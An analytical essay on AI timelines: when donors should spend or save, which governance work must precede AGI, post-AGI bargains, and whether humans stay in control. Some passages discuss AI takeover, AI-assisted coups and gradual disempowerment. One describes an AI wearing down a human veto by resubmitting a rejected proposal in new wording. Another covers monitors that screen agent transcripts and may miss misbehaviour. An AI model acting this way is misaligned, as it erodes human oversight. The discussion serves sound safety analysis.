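Even if they are right, a patient fund needs time to increase its share of the world's wealth. Suppose capital earns 30 per cent a year and owners on average reinvest 60 per cent of their income. The world economy then grows by 18 per cent a year, and a fund that reinvests everything grows by 30 per cent. The fund's share would increase sevenfold in about 20 years, compared with 200 years at today's one-point advantage in growth. But in three years its share would grow by only a third. If capital earned 100 per cent a year and reinvestment rates stayed the same, the fund's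 share would nearly double in three years.

### Would money still buy influence?

These calculations assume that the donor keeps the money and can still use it. Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital heavily, with higher rates for larger fortunes, because they see no other way to stop inequality from growing without limit. They also suggest extending minimum spending rules to individuals. Either policy could shrink a large fund being saved for later.

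Governments might find such taxes hard to collect. If an investor has equal capital in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or after a year at 100 per cent. This faster shift would help a fund escape taxation, but it would also help an autocracy with low taxes attract enough industry to threaten its rivals.

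A seizure of power is a more serious danger. A board that controlled superintelligence unopposed wouldn't need donations and could ignore lobbyists, so a donor could offer it little except arguments. If several governments and companies share power, money can still pay for lawyers, research and political campaigns. So the chance that saved money will buy no influence depends heavily on how the early decisions turn out.

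Whether saving is worthwhile also depends on who controls computing power. After AGI, a donor would probably want to spend mostly on AI labour, but a company short of chips might keep its best systems for itself, or a government might reserve those systems for the army. Shares in the company would pay dividends but wouldn't give the donor any right to use its models. A foundation that wanted help during a constitutional conference might do better to sign a contract for computing time in advance than to buy shares, though a government could override the contract.

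One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay replied that the human share of capital would probably fall to roughly zero, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems would know more about them than human investors. Trammell and Patel do expect everyone to have access to AI investment advice, but this helps only if the AI advisers act in their clients' interests. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about advanced AI often depend on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd. A patient donor would need to defend the assumption that present-day property rights will survive.

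Tristan Cook, who has modelled the timing of AI safety spending, guesses that capital most likely won't be useful after superintelligence, and that donors should therefore give more aggressively now. Nobody has good evidence for a specific probability. If a donor is 90 per cent sure that money will be useless in three years, and can earn 5 per cent a year until then, waiting is justified only if later opportunities would be more than eight times as good as today's.

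High returns and useless money might also go together, which the simple test hides. Imagine an even chance of two futures:

- In an explosion, money grows eightfold in three years, but a single board controls everything and money buys nothing.
- In an ordinary economy, money grows 1.16-fold and buys as much influence as it does now.

A donor's savings have a 50 per cent chance of growing eightfold in a future where money is useless, and a 50 per cent chance of growing 1.16-fold in a future where it is useful. The expected useful return is therefore half of 1.16, or 0.58 for each unit saved, so the donor should spend now. Multiplying the average growth of 4.6 by the 50 per cent chance that money is useful gives 2.3, which wrongly suggests saving because it counts growth that occurs only when money is useless.

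Funds can also fail for ordinary reasons. In October 2022, Cook and Guillaume Corlouer named the FTX Foundation among the organisations with a crucial role in reducing risks from AI. The cryptocurrency exchange that financed it filed for bankruptcy the following month.

### What a few years could teach

Compression weakens MacAskill's argument from knowledge less, because that argument depends on progress rather than calendar time. In the conservative scenario of MacAskill and Moorhouse, the first century's worth of technological progress after parity takes about five and a half years. A donor who invested at 5 per cent for that long would earn about 31 per cent, while one who waited a full century without compression would see the money grow 130-fold, but both could draw on a similar amount of new science. The shorter wait would also be safer. At a 1 per cent annual risk of failure, the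 chance of losing everything is about 5 per cent over five and a half years and 63 per cent over a century.

In MacAskill's example, waiting raises the chance of a good decision from 60 to 80 per cent, so each unit of money does a third more good. If the money also earns 5 per cent a year for three years, saving beats spending as long as the chance of failure is below 35 per cent. Without the better knowledge, that chance would have to be below 14 per cent.

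Donors can also wait to see which opportunities appear. In another of MacAskill's examples, the best option today is worth 1 unit, and the best option later is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5. The average is 1.25, so it's better to wait. If the chance of getting 2 is only 10 per cent, the average falls to 0.65, and it's better to spend now. A compressed timeline could settle such uncertainty quickly. Within a few years of AGI, a donor might know whether governments planned to divide up the asteroids at a conference or leave them to whoever arrived first, and could fund lawyers in the first case or arms control in the second.

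The weak point is moral knowledge, which MacAskill counts as the most important advance since 1600. Past moral progress took more than good arguments. Opponents of slavery had to persuade millions of people, many of whom had an interest in keeping it. AI systems might produce a century's worth of moral philosophy in months, but donors might still be unable to tell which of it was right. MacAskill also observes that fast change makes long-term plans less reliable, which removes an advantage longtermists have in calmer times.

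Some valuable lessons will come before AGI. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated how much a funder would gain by adjusting its spending after changing its mind about when AGI will arrive. A funder who was nearly certain of a middling date and then came to expect an early one would do 40 per cent better by adjusting. For a change in the other direction, the gain was 20 per cent.

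### How much to keep for the arrival of AGI

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives the most detailed answer to when a donor should spend on the early hinge. It models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year, the funder can spend on research, which improves the ability to make AI safe, or on influence over the companies and governments that develop it. Unspent money earns a return. Research can go out of date, and influence gets more expensive as competitors arrive.

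The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve. The first efforts barely raise it, further efforts raise it steeply, and then the gains level off. Cook and Corlouer let a computer find the spending plan that gives the best overall chance, given the user's beliefs about when AGI will arrive. With their own best guesses, the funder should spend these shares of its capital each year between 2022 and 2030:

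| Median date for AGI | If safety is easy | If it is of medium difficulty | If it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

They put actual spending at no more than 3 per cent a year. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, the funder does best to wait until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but it has no time to wait if AGI is close.

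Even rapid spending can leave something for the end. A fund that spent 30 per cent of its capital at the start of each year and earned 8.5 per cent on the rest would still have about 11 per cent of its original value after eight years. Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive and can spend on last-minute work. Compared with having no alarm, spending 10 per cent of the money over six months raised the model's measure of success by 36 per cent, and spending 20 per cent over a year raised it by 56 per cent. To their surprise, the prospect of an alarm also made it better to spend faster beforehand.

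Cook and Corlouer say that their model handles other people's research poorly and keeps the rate of diminishing returns fixed. For a donor interested in late hinges, a bigger limitation is that the model assigns no value to money left over once AGI has gone well. The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also has a funder who pays for safety research before AGI, but the funder's aim is to do as much good as possible with the money that remains after a friendly AGI arrives. Neither model includes a constitutional conference or a contest over digital rights that the leftover money might influence, so neither can be used to estimate how large a fund for a late hinge should be.

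### Which donors does compression refute?

Three donors would respond differently to the same evidence. One invests for 200 years, one keeps a reserve for the few years after AGI, and one spends everything now.

Compression weakens the case for the 200-year fund most. If the important decisions all come within a few years of AGI and are final, the fund will mature too late to affect them, and its 17,000-fold growth will be worthless. But MacAskill expects two-thirds of the variance in the future's value to remain in 2100. If that is a rough guide to how much influence will be left, a fund whose share of world wealth had grown sevenfold could still do about four and a half times as much good as spending the money now, provided it survived intact. A 1 per cent annual risk of losing the fund would remove that advantage. Compression makes such a fund much less attractive, but it doesn't show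 that every donor should close theirs.

The donor with a reserve already accepts the compressed timeline. Saving makes sense for this donor, even without centuries of interest, if opportunities after AGI are somewhat better than the ones before it, or if the donor will then have a much better idea of how to use them. The money has to be available within weeks, because a conference on the solar system would be over long before a 30-year bond matured. Compression narrows the period this donor has to prepare for but doesn't remove the reason to save.

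Donors who spend everything now can claim that compression has weakened the main alternative, which is saving for later. They still have to show that the next dollar does more good today than it would in a reserve. Some spending clearly does, because certain work has to be finished before AGI arrives. Cook's case for faster spending depends on how soon AGI arrives, not on how quickly the later decisions follow. In *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience*, he writes that if he thought AGI was less likely than not to arrive this century, he would almost certainly want donors to spend less now.

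## What must be done before AI can help?

The choice between acting now and waiting applies to work as well as money. A lawyer could draft rules for asteroid mining this year, or wait until an AI can draft better ones in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse call for preparation, but they also raise an argument that nearly all such work should wait. They think it is right about many projects but wrong about some of the most important ones. If superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, it will take over and the mining rules won't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to write the rules. By this argument, the lawyer has wasted a year either way, and only work on alignment is worth doing now.

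### Work that can wait

Their example of work that should wait is drug discovery. If AI is about to find drugs much faster than people can, a chemist who searches for candidates by hand will help only the patients treated before that AI arrives, because its discoveries will then far outnumber the chemist's. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences to come late in a technology explosion, so they would have only a few people develop expertise in these now.

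Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives a more general reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who works on a distant threat may pick the wrong threat, or the wrong part of it, or do what others would have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specialised research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. But he thought that recruiting people, or changing the direction of a whole field, could be worth ten times as much if done early. He was planning for decades, since the experts he cited expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. On a shorter timeline, recruitment has less time to produce results, but AIs doing research would overtake early specialised work even sooner.

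*Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, favours early work if all else is equal, partly because more people will probably work on the same risks later. AGI would make that reason much stronger, because an hour of human work adds little once millions of AI researchers are available. People should therefore spend their time on work that can't wait for those researchers.

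A high risk of misalignment does not make all other preparation pointless. In the forum discussion of Forethought's paper, Greg Colbourn put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90 per cent and argued that this risk overwhelms every other concern. Moorhouse replied that a car crash on the way to the ceremony would ruin a wedding, yet couples don't spend the whole wedding budget on car safety. He compared someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent with someone who puts it at 1 per cent. Preparation for a world without a takeover has a 40 per cent chance of being useful by the first person's estimate and a 99 per cent chance by the second's, so the first should value it about 0.4 times as much. At Colbourn's 90 per cent, the figure is about 0.1.

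Colbourn answered that the only way to avoid a takeover is not to build superintelligence, in which case there will be nothing else to prepare for. That follows if alignment is impossible. If alignment is only difficult, a high risk of failure makes other preparation less valuable but not worthless.

### Problems that arrive before the help

The claim about aligned AI assumes that the help comes in time. AI that can disrupt public debate may arrive before AI that can repair it. Advertisers already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on digital persuasion, so persuasive AI will have customers from the start. It can also do good. In one experiment MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But people who know how persuasive AI can be may stop trusting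 any argument it makes, so by the time a superintelligence can offer excellent advice, voters may already have decided to ignore it.

Seizures of power are a more serious case. A president or company head who already commands soldiers or money needs less help to take over a country than an AI that starts with nothing, so an AI-assisted coup could become possible before superintelligence exists. Once it succeeded, nobody could ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the coup's leaders would control it and it would be perfectly aligned with them. The sceptic's argument leaves this out because it assumes that whoever controls an aligned AI will use it to solve everyone's problems.

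### Precedents and slow institutions

Early rules can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Basic protocols that engineers designed decades ago still shape the internet, as does Section 230, a 1996 American law that limits websites' liability for what their users post. AI agents will need comparable rules, such as on how to trace an agent's actions to its user or whether a country must hand over a rogue agent that has crossed its digital borders. Governments are also setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how large their drone armies become.

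Precedent is a fairly weak reason for haste, though. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years, but for most of that time few countries could do much in space. Its survival is weak evidence of how it would fare if a century of technological progress happened in a decade.

Delays that AI can't remove are a better reason to start work early. AI could draft a treaty in minutes, but ministers would still have to trust one another and parliaments would have to ratify it. Officials who have never thought about digital minds may not learn fast enough to judge the advice they receive. Ord adds that some research has to go through a long series of stages, each depending on the one before. He was unsure how early such work has to start, but the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

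American senators serve six-year terms, so in the conservative scenario a senator elected just before parity could be in office for the entire first century's worth of technological progress. Company heads stay in post for similar periods, and replacing one can take months or years. Voters, shareholders and journalists who want more responsible people in charge of superintelligence have to act while they can still influence who gets the job.

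AI researchers have even less time. Today they can refuse to work for a company they consider reckless, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a "union of concerned computer scientists" to do this together. But AGI can, by definition, do their jobs, so a threat to resign that might stop a project six months before AGI could have no effect six months after it.

### Who gets AI advice, and when

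Early work can also determine whether AI help reaches the people who need it. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best AI models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing rules, arrange secure access and train staff in advance. If AI labour grows 25-fold a year, an office six months behind will have a fifth as much of it as one that keeps up.

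Researchers can get useful AI sooner by collecting data for a particular field or working out which questions to ask it. Having it a few months earlier might mean that help arrives before a problem instead of after it. Colbourn objected that speeding up superintelligence raises the risk of a takeover. Moorhouse replied that he wanted to speed up particular helpful uses, not the most advanced models in general. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because a tool that reasons well about treaties could probably help with AI research too.

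Access to AI advice helps only if the advice is good. An AI adviser could flatter a president or challenge him, and if he planned to stay in power illegally, it could help or refuse. Developers make these choices when they write a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave. If only company leaders and a few officials have the best advisers, everyone else will also find it harder to hold them to account.

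### Deals that depend on uncertainty

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and the winner will control everything. One has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other has 20 per cent. Each values a share x of the world's future resources at u(x) = √x. This function is concave, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

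For the weaker country, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.2 × √1 = 0.20. The stronger country gains as well, because a guaranteed 80 per cent is worth about 0.89 to it and an 80 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.80. Each country's expected share is unchanged, but neither risks ending up with nothing.

They could agree on other splits too. A country with probability p of winning values the gamble at p, the same as a guaranteed share of p². The stronger country should therefore accept anything above 64 per cent, and the weaker one anything above 4 per cent. That leaves a surplus of 32 per cent to bargain over. In general the surplus is

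1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

It is largest at even odds and falls to zero when the winner is certain. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an article from Forethought, works through a version with more cautious countries. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps one. Each country values resources by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each country would accept just over 100 guaranteed units, or 1 per cent of the total, in place of the gamble.

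| Leader's chance of winning | Surplus, √x | Least the leader accepts, √x | Surplus, logarithm | Least the leader accepts, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 98% | 1% |
| 80% | 32% | 64% | 84% | 16% |
| 90% | 18% | 81% | 60% | 40% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 90% | 37% | 63% |
| 99% | 2% | 98% | 9% | 91% |

With the logarithm, the leader will accept an even split until its chance of winning passes about 92 per cent, and with the square root, until it passes about 71 per cent. If a government valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, a deal would create no surplus at any odds. A government that wants safety and prosperity for its citizens could be content with a small part of the galaxy, but one that wants to spread its ideology as widely as possible might prefer to gamble.

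Both calculations also assume that the countries agree on the odds. If each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, then with the square root each demands at least 64 per cent, and no deal is possible. With the logarithm each demands only 16 per cent, so they could agree despite their overconfidence.

Waiting for better information tends to shrink the surplus. Suppose the leader's chance is 80 per cent today, and next year's news is equally likely to raise it to 100 per cent or lower it to 60. With the square root, the surplus is 32 per cent today. After the news it would be either zero or 48 per cent, an average of 24 per cent. The Forethought article shows that the leader may still be tempted to hold out for better terms, but the weaker country can offer the leader a larger part of the surplus to sign now.

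Individuals could also make trades based on uncertainty. In one of the article's examples, Annie and Bob are equally likely to receive 100 units each or 10 each, depending on whether space makes everyone rich. Bob is cautious and Annie isn't, so he promises her 30 units if they become rich and she promises him 8 if they don't. Annie then expects to receive 66 units on average, up from 55. Bob expects to receive less on average, but because his risk is lower, he values his position as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

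People could bet on philosophy. Someone who cares about resources mainly if objective moral facts exist could trade with someone who cares equally either way, and an AI they both trusted could later decide who won. Courts might not enforce such contracts if the stakes are future income. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, so a claim to stars that no government has granted would make poor security.

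### Would the winner keep its promise?

A country that promised its rival 20 per cent and then won the race could break its promise and keep everything. If the value of a share is its square root, this would raise the value of the winner's share from 0.89 to 1. A reader of Forethought's summary of the article, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. *Law Following AI 3* argues that AI systems willing to break the law for their users would make promises about conduct after AGI even harder to believe.

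How much trust a deal requires depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose the odds of winning the race are even and the countries agree to share equally. If a broken deal put them back in the race with the same odds, even a small chance of success would make it worth signing. But if a country that kept its word would lose everything to one that cheated, it should sign only if it is more than 71 per cent sure that the deal will hold, or 54 per cent with the logarithm.

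One way to enforce a deal is for both countries to grow in step and retaliate against small violations before they become large ones. Arms control treaties similarly used inspections and satellites to detect violations, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that neither superpower could attack without fear of retaliation. Growing in step works only if no single secret advance is decisive, and satellites can't detect advances such as a better training algorithm.

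AI might make stronger promises possible. A country could put AI systems in charge of retaliation, or build a joint military force with its rival, run by AI that both had designed to uphold the treaty. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies such commitment devices and describes the practical problems with each. But countries have to sign any such agreement while the odds are uncertain, which may be before anyone has tested the AI meant to enforce it.

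On the forum where finm (2026) posted the same summary, one commenter proposed that the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligence that represents both countries' values, so that neither could win and then break its promise. Michael Dickens replied that two countries able to cooperate that closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus that it can be made safe. Either plan would require both governments to open their AI projects to inspection, so work on inspection is useful even before anyone chooses between them.

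### The case against acting early

Early decisions can be foolish as well as premature. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People who traded away claims to space before AGI could make the same mistake, and they could never earn the wealth back if AI had made their labour worthless. The Forethought article on deals suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can stake, perhaps at 10 per cent, and letting a later AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise at the time.

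American laws on digital minds show how quickly early rules can spread. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The article criticizes these laws for closing the question permanently while research is still arriving. Legislatures can repeal them, but only if enough legislators vote to do so, and the digital minds affected would have no vote.

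*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which counts such bills in twelve states, argues that lawmakers can't settle a scientific and philosophical question and should avoid any lasting decision on personhood for now. In an opinion piece for News From The States, the directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship also worry that Ohio's bill would set a precedent elsewhere. Precedent is therefore also a reason not to act early, because if early rules last, the bad ones will too. If they don't last, the work put into good ones may be wasted.

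In reply to finm's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that truly wise deals would look much like the ones Forethought describes. He suggested that the parties could agree on general principles and trust wiser successors to interpret them fairly, instead of fixing what each side will exchange. Before knowing which of them will win, two rivals could then promise to share power and leave the details until they have better advice. But a vague promise is easier to evade, so at least the minimum shares would have to be explicit.

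### Which parts of the three decisions can wait?

The six months before AGI and the six months after it are nearly the same for an investor but very different for a diplomat. Before AGI, the diplomat might have a rival who is willing to share power. Afterwards, the diplomat might have excellent AI advice but nobody left to bargain with. Each of the three large decisions has some parts that should be handled before AGI and others that people could handle better afterwards.

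In the constitutional decision, the rules about whom powerful AI obeys can't wait, because developers build them into the system. Limits on seizing power can't wait either. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, but once it becomes clear who could do so, those people will have a reason to object. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill also suggests buying military AI from several suppliers, which would be easier to arrange before one company's systems run the whole army. The detailed text of a world constitution, including its voting rules and courts, can wait, because AI advisers could later compare thousands of drafts, as long as no single group already has enough power to ignore them all.

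For digital minds, the urgent question is what developers train AI systems to say about themselves. If companies teach their models to deny having feelings, later researchers will find it harder to use the models' reports as evidence, even if the science of consciousness has improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring that any sentient digital mind be able to express its interests accurately and refuse tasks for good reasons. Liability rules for AI agents are also urgent. Theories of consciousness, voting rights, and the problem of how to count thousands of nearly identical copies can wait, since they depend on research that AI could speed up.

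The part of space governance that can't wait for AI's help is a rule against one country seizing most of the solar system's resources. An episode of Forethought's podcast considers whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, and how this might shape a bargain between China and the United States. That uncertainty gives both countries a reason to agree now. They could have the rule take effect only when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's, so it would cost today's companies nothing. But the rule might not last until then, and 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that the path to making a real difference is less clear in this field than in its top recommended areas.

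Dividing up the stars can wait until AI advisers have helped people think about it, provided nobody launches probes in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that any new space treaty include a clause allowing missions beyond the solar system only with broad international consent. Few governments have reason to oppose such a clause today, because none is about to send probes to claim another star, but the first country to build a suitable launcher would have a strong reason to vote against it.

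## Would unaided humans still be making the decisions?

A government could vote on a treaty about interstellar launches while AI systems supplied every fact its ministers knew and all the text they read. People who write about AI would say that the ministers were still "in the loop". That phrase can mean that the law requires a person's approval, that the person has time to think, that the person understands the proposal, or that the outcome depends on what the person decides.

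Officials could keep their legal authority to make decisions but lose the time to consider them, the ability to understand them and the power to affect the outcome. Suppose a minister has to sign every licence for launching industrial machinery into space. At ten licences a week, she reads each one and questions the applicants. When AI-designed projects raise the number to 2,000 a week, her legal powers stay the same, but she has only 72 seconds for each licence in a 40-hour week. The machines are now so complicated that no engineer in her department can tell her what they do. If she refuses a licence, the company launches from another country a month later.

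Human approval can also stop affecting outcomes even when people have enough time and advice. British monarchs have plenty of both and must still approve every Act of Parliament, but none has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. A veto can weaken even if its holder uses it conscientiously. If an official has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting a bad proposal each time, and an AI keeps resubmitting it in new wording, the proposal has an 89 per cent chance of getting through within ten attempts.

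### Kennedy's 20 minutes

Time is the easiest of these to measure. Forethought imagines the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Second World War then lasts about seven months, and the Manhattan Project starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. On a Soviet submarine, the captain wrongly thinks war has begun and wants to fire a nuclear torpedo, and the officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk him out of it.

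Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real negotiations. He later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, he believed their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Many of the president's advisers at first favoured air strikes, and they argued for several days before settling on a blockade.

Technology can speed up without people thinking, talking or learning any faster. If everything sped up equally, Kennedy would think ten times faster too, and events would unfold as they did before. To show the difference, Forethought offers another version of the thought experiment, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. In the conservative scenario for research, the second century's worth of progress takes two and a half years, which would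 be like everyone being awake for 25 minutes a day.

The 20-minute figure probably exaggerates how much shorter a crisis would be. Khrushchev also had to read letters, consult colleagues and sleep, so a standoff between two human leaders would not end ten times sooner just because laboratories worked ten times faster. Deadlines shrink most when they depend on how fast machines work. If a rival's industry in space doubles every six months, a government that wants to stop it has to act within months, even if its cabinet usually takes longer.

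The version with short waking hours is a better guide because it reflects the limit on people's total attention. If ten times as many decisions reach the same people each year, each decision gets a tenth of the attention. Governments could hire more officials to handle much of the extra work, but a country has only one president and one parliament to make the biggest decisions.

### A whole era in a year or two

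Robin Hanson takes uneven speed much further in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines that engineers learn to copy human brains into software before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. The copies, which he calls ems, do almost all the work. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, and the economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans have a marginal role and live mostly off their investments. The era may last only a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

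If a human government took two weeks to consult its citizens, ems would wait the equivalent of 38 years for the answer. The 30 million AI systems in Davidson and Houlden's illustration, which think 120 times faster than people, would wait about four and a half years. In both cases, humans could still own much of the economy and hold every public office, but they would be too slow to deal with most of what happened.

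Ems, or emulations of human brains, complicate the question of who counts as human, because they start with the memories and personalities of real people. If ems wrote a constitution, minds of human origin would have written it, but no unaided human would have taken part. Today's AI systems are not copies of anyone's brain, so they lack this continuity with real people.

### Why people would hand decisions over

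Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments would hand more and more decisions to AI because it made those decisions better and more cheaply than people did.

Competition is one reason humans might stop making the decisions. A company that carefully checks its AI's investments and choice of suppliers will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may eventually go out of business. Cost is another reason, since human experts take years to train, while a company with enough hardware can copy an AI and run it around the clock. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people that don't apply to AI. And AI work may become too fast and complex to oversee closely, even for a company willing to pay for it.

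Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over. Fewer people will then be able to check the work, even where the law still requires a human signature.

Their main argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human labour, as well as because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Such an economy has to produce much of what people want, and a government funded by their taxes has a reason to keep them content. If AI did the work, companies and governments could prosper without human workers. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying against limits on AI, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the change.

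People might not notice at first that AI was making more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while AI makes a growing proportion of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford even land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its company wanted, so alignment alone would not be enough to prevent them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

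Citizens would not necessarily lose political power if their government stopped depending on their work for its income. Many governments that live on oil money neglect their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that comes from few people's work. Norway is an imperfect test, though, because it still taxes its people heavily and needs them as workers, officials and soldiers.

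*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. But if displaced workers stopped buying things or revolted, the money for better AI might run out before AI had taken over many decisions. "Gradual" means that there is no sudden takeover, so on a compressed timeline the whole process could still take just a few years.

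### Can people just set the goals?

People can stay in charge without making every decision. They could set the goals, let AI work out the details, and keep a veto over the most important choices. A parliament that doesn't know how to mine an asteroid could still decide that no country may own more than a tenth of the solar system.

Many people already use AI in this way. Webull summarises a study by Stanford researchers of how people work with Anthropic's model Claude. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. People usually adapted its answers instead of copying them word for word.

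Anthropic's own researchers delegate more. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

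Anthropic reported these figures about itself and used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The 26 per cent is a share of work, so it doesn't show how many of the important choices people still made.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, and research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If people had spent ten seconds checking each decision, the company would have needed over 17,000 full-time reviewers. Instead, software screened every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

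A second automated system reviewed the agents' transcripts afterwards. Each week it flagged about 100,000 of them, or one or two per thousand, and passed about 50 to people. So only about one transcript in one or two million reached a human reviewer this way, though engineers also look at the work of agents they supervise. Reviewers can study 50 cases a week carefully and have the authority to act on what they find, but software chooses the cases, so they may never hear about kinds of misbehaviour that it misses.

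Anthropic's customers have also handed over some approvals. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reports that from 14 August, the coding assistant Claude Code would by default let a classifier approve most actions for several groups of subscribers, instead of asking them each time. A user who accepts the default still decides what to build but no longer approves each step.

Outsiders find it hard to tell how much people still contribute. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be read in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

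Asking the staff doesn't solve the problem. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of AI use, which Anthropic had cited in its February risk report, provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

AI may also need human help for longer than its test scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than forecasters have projected from benchmarks. He finds that the length of research task OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. This is good evidence that people still matter to the work in 2026, but weaker evidence about their role after AGI.

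People could keep a veto, but to make the decisions themselves they would also need some control over the options. If an AI drafts a thousand constitutions and shows delegates three, the delegates can reject all three but can't choose one they never see. To pick the draft that best serves their goals, they would have to know how the AI chose those three.

### Slow institutions and fast machines

A slow institution can hold up a fast one that needs its approval. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company as Claude generates more code. Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. If people have to do a fraction h of a job, and AI does the rest s times faster, then

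overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people do a tenth of the work, the job can never go more than ten times faster, however good the AI. Courts, elections and parliamentary votes could limit speed in a similar way. An AI might draft a world constitution in an afternoon, but if voters have to approve it in a referendum six months later, they have six months to debate it.

The same formula shows why companies and governments would want to remove the human step. If AI does nine-tenths of a job a hundred times faster, the tenth left to humans takes up 92 per cent of the total time. A rival that dropped the human part would finish in about a twelfth of the time. Managers might tolerate that delay for a vote on a constitution, but would be much less patient with thousands of routine approvals.

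A slow institution also can't stop anyone who doesn't need its approval. A country can't join a treaty until its government ratifies it, but a company may not need anyone's permission to launch a mining robot. If the company uses the robot to claim an asteroid before parliament has debated who should own it, a later debate may not change the outcome.

### Would AI advice improve human judgement?

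Good AI advisers could explain a proposal, find its weaknesses and answer questions at any hour, but advice improves a decision only if people can tell when to trust it. Forethought thinks superintelligent advisers might help significantly, although human brains and fixed schedules would still limit good decision-making.

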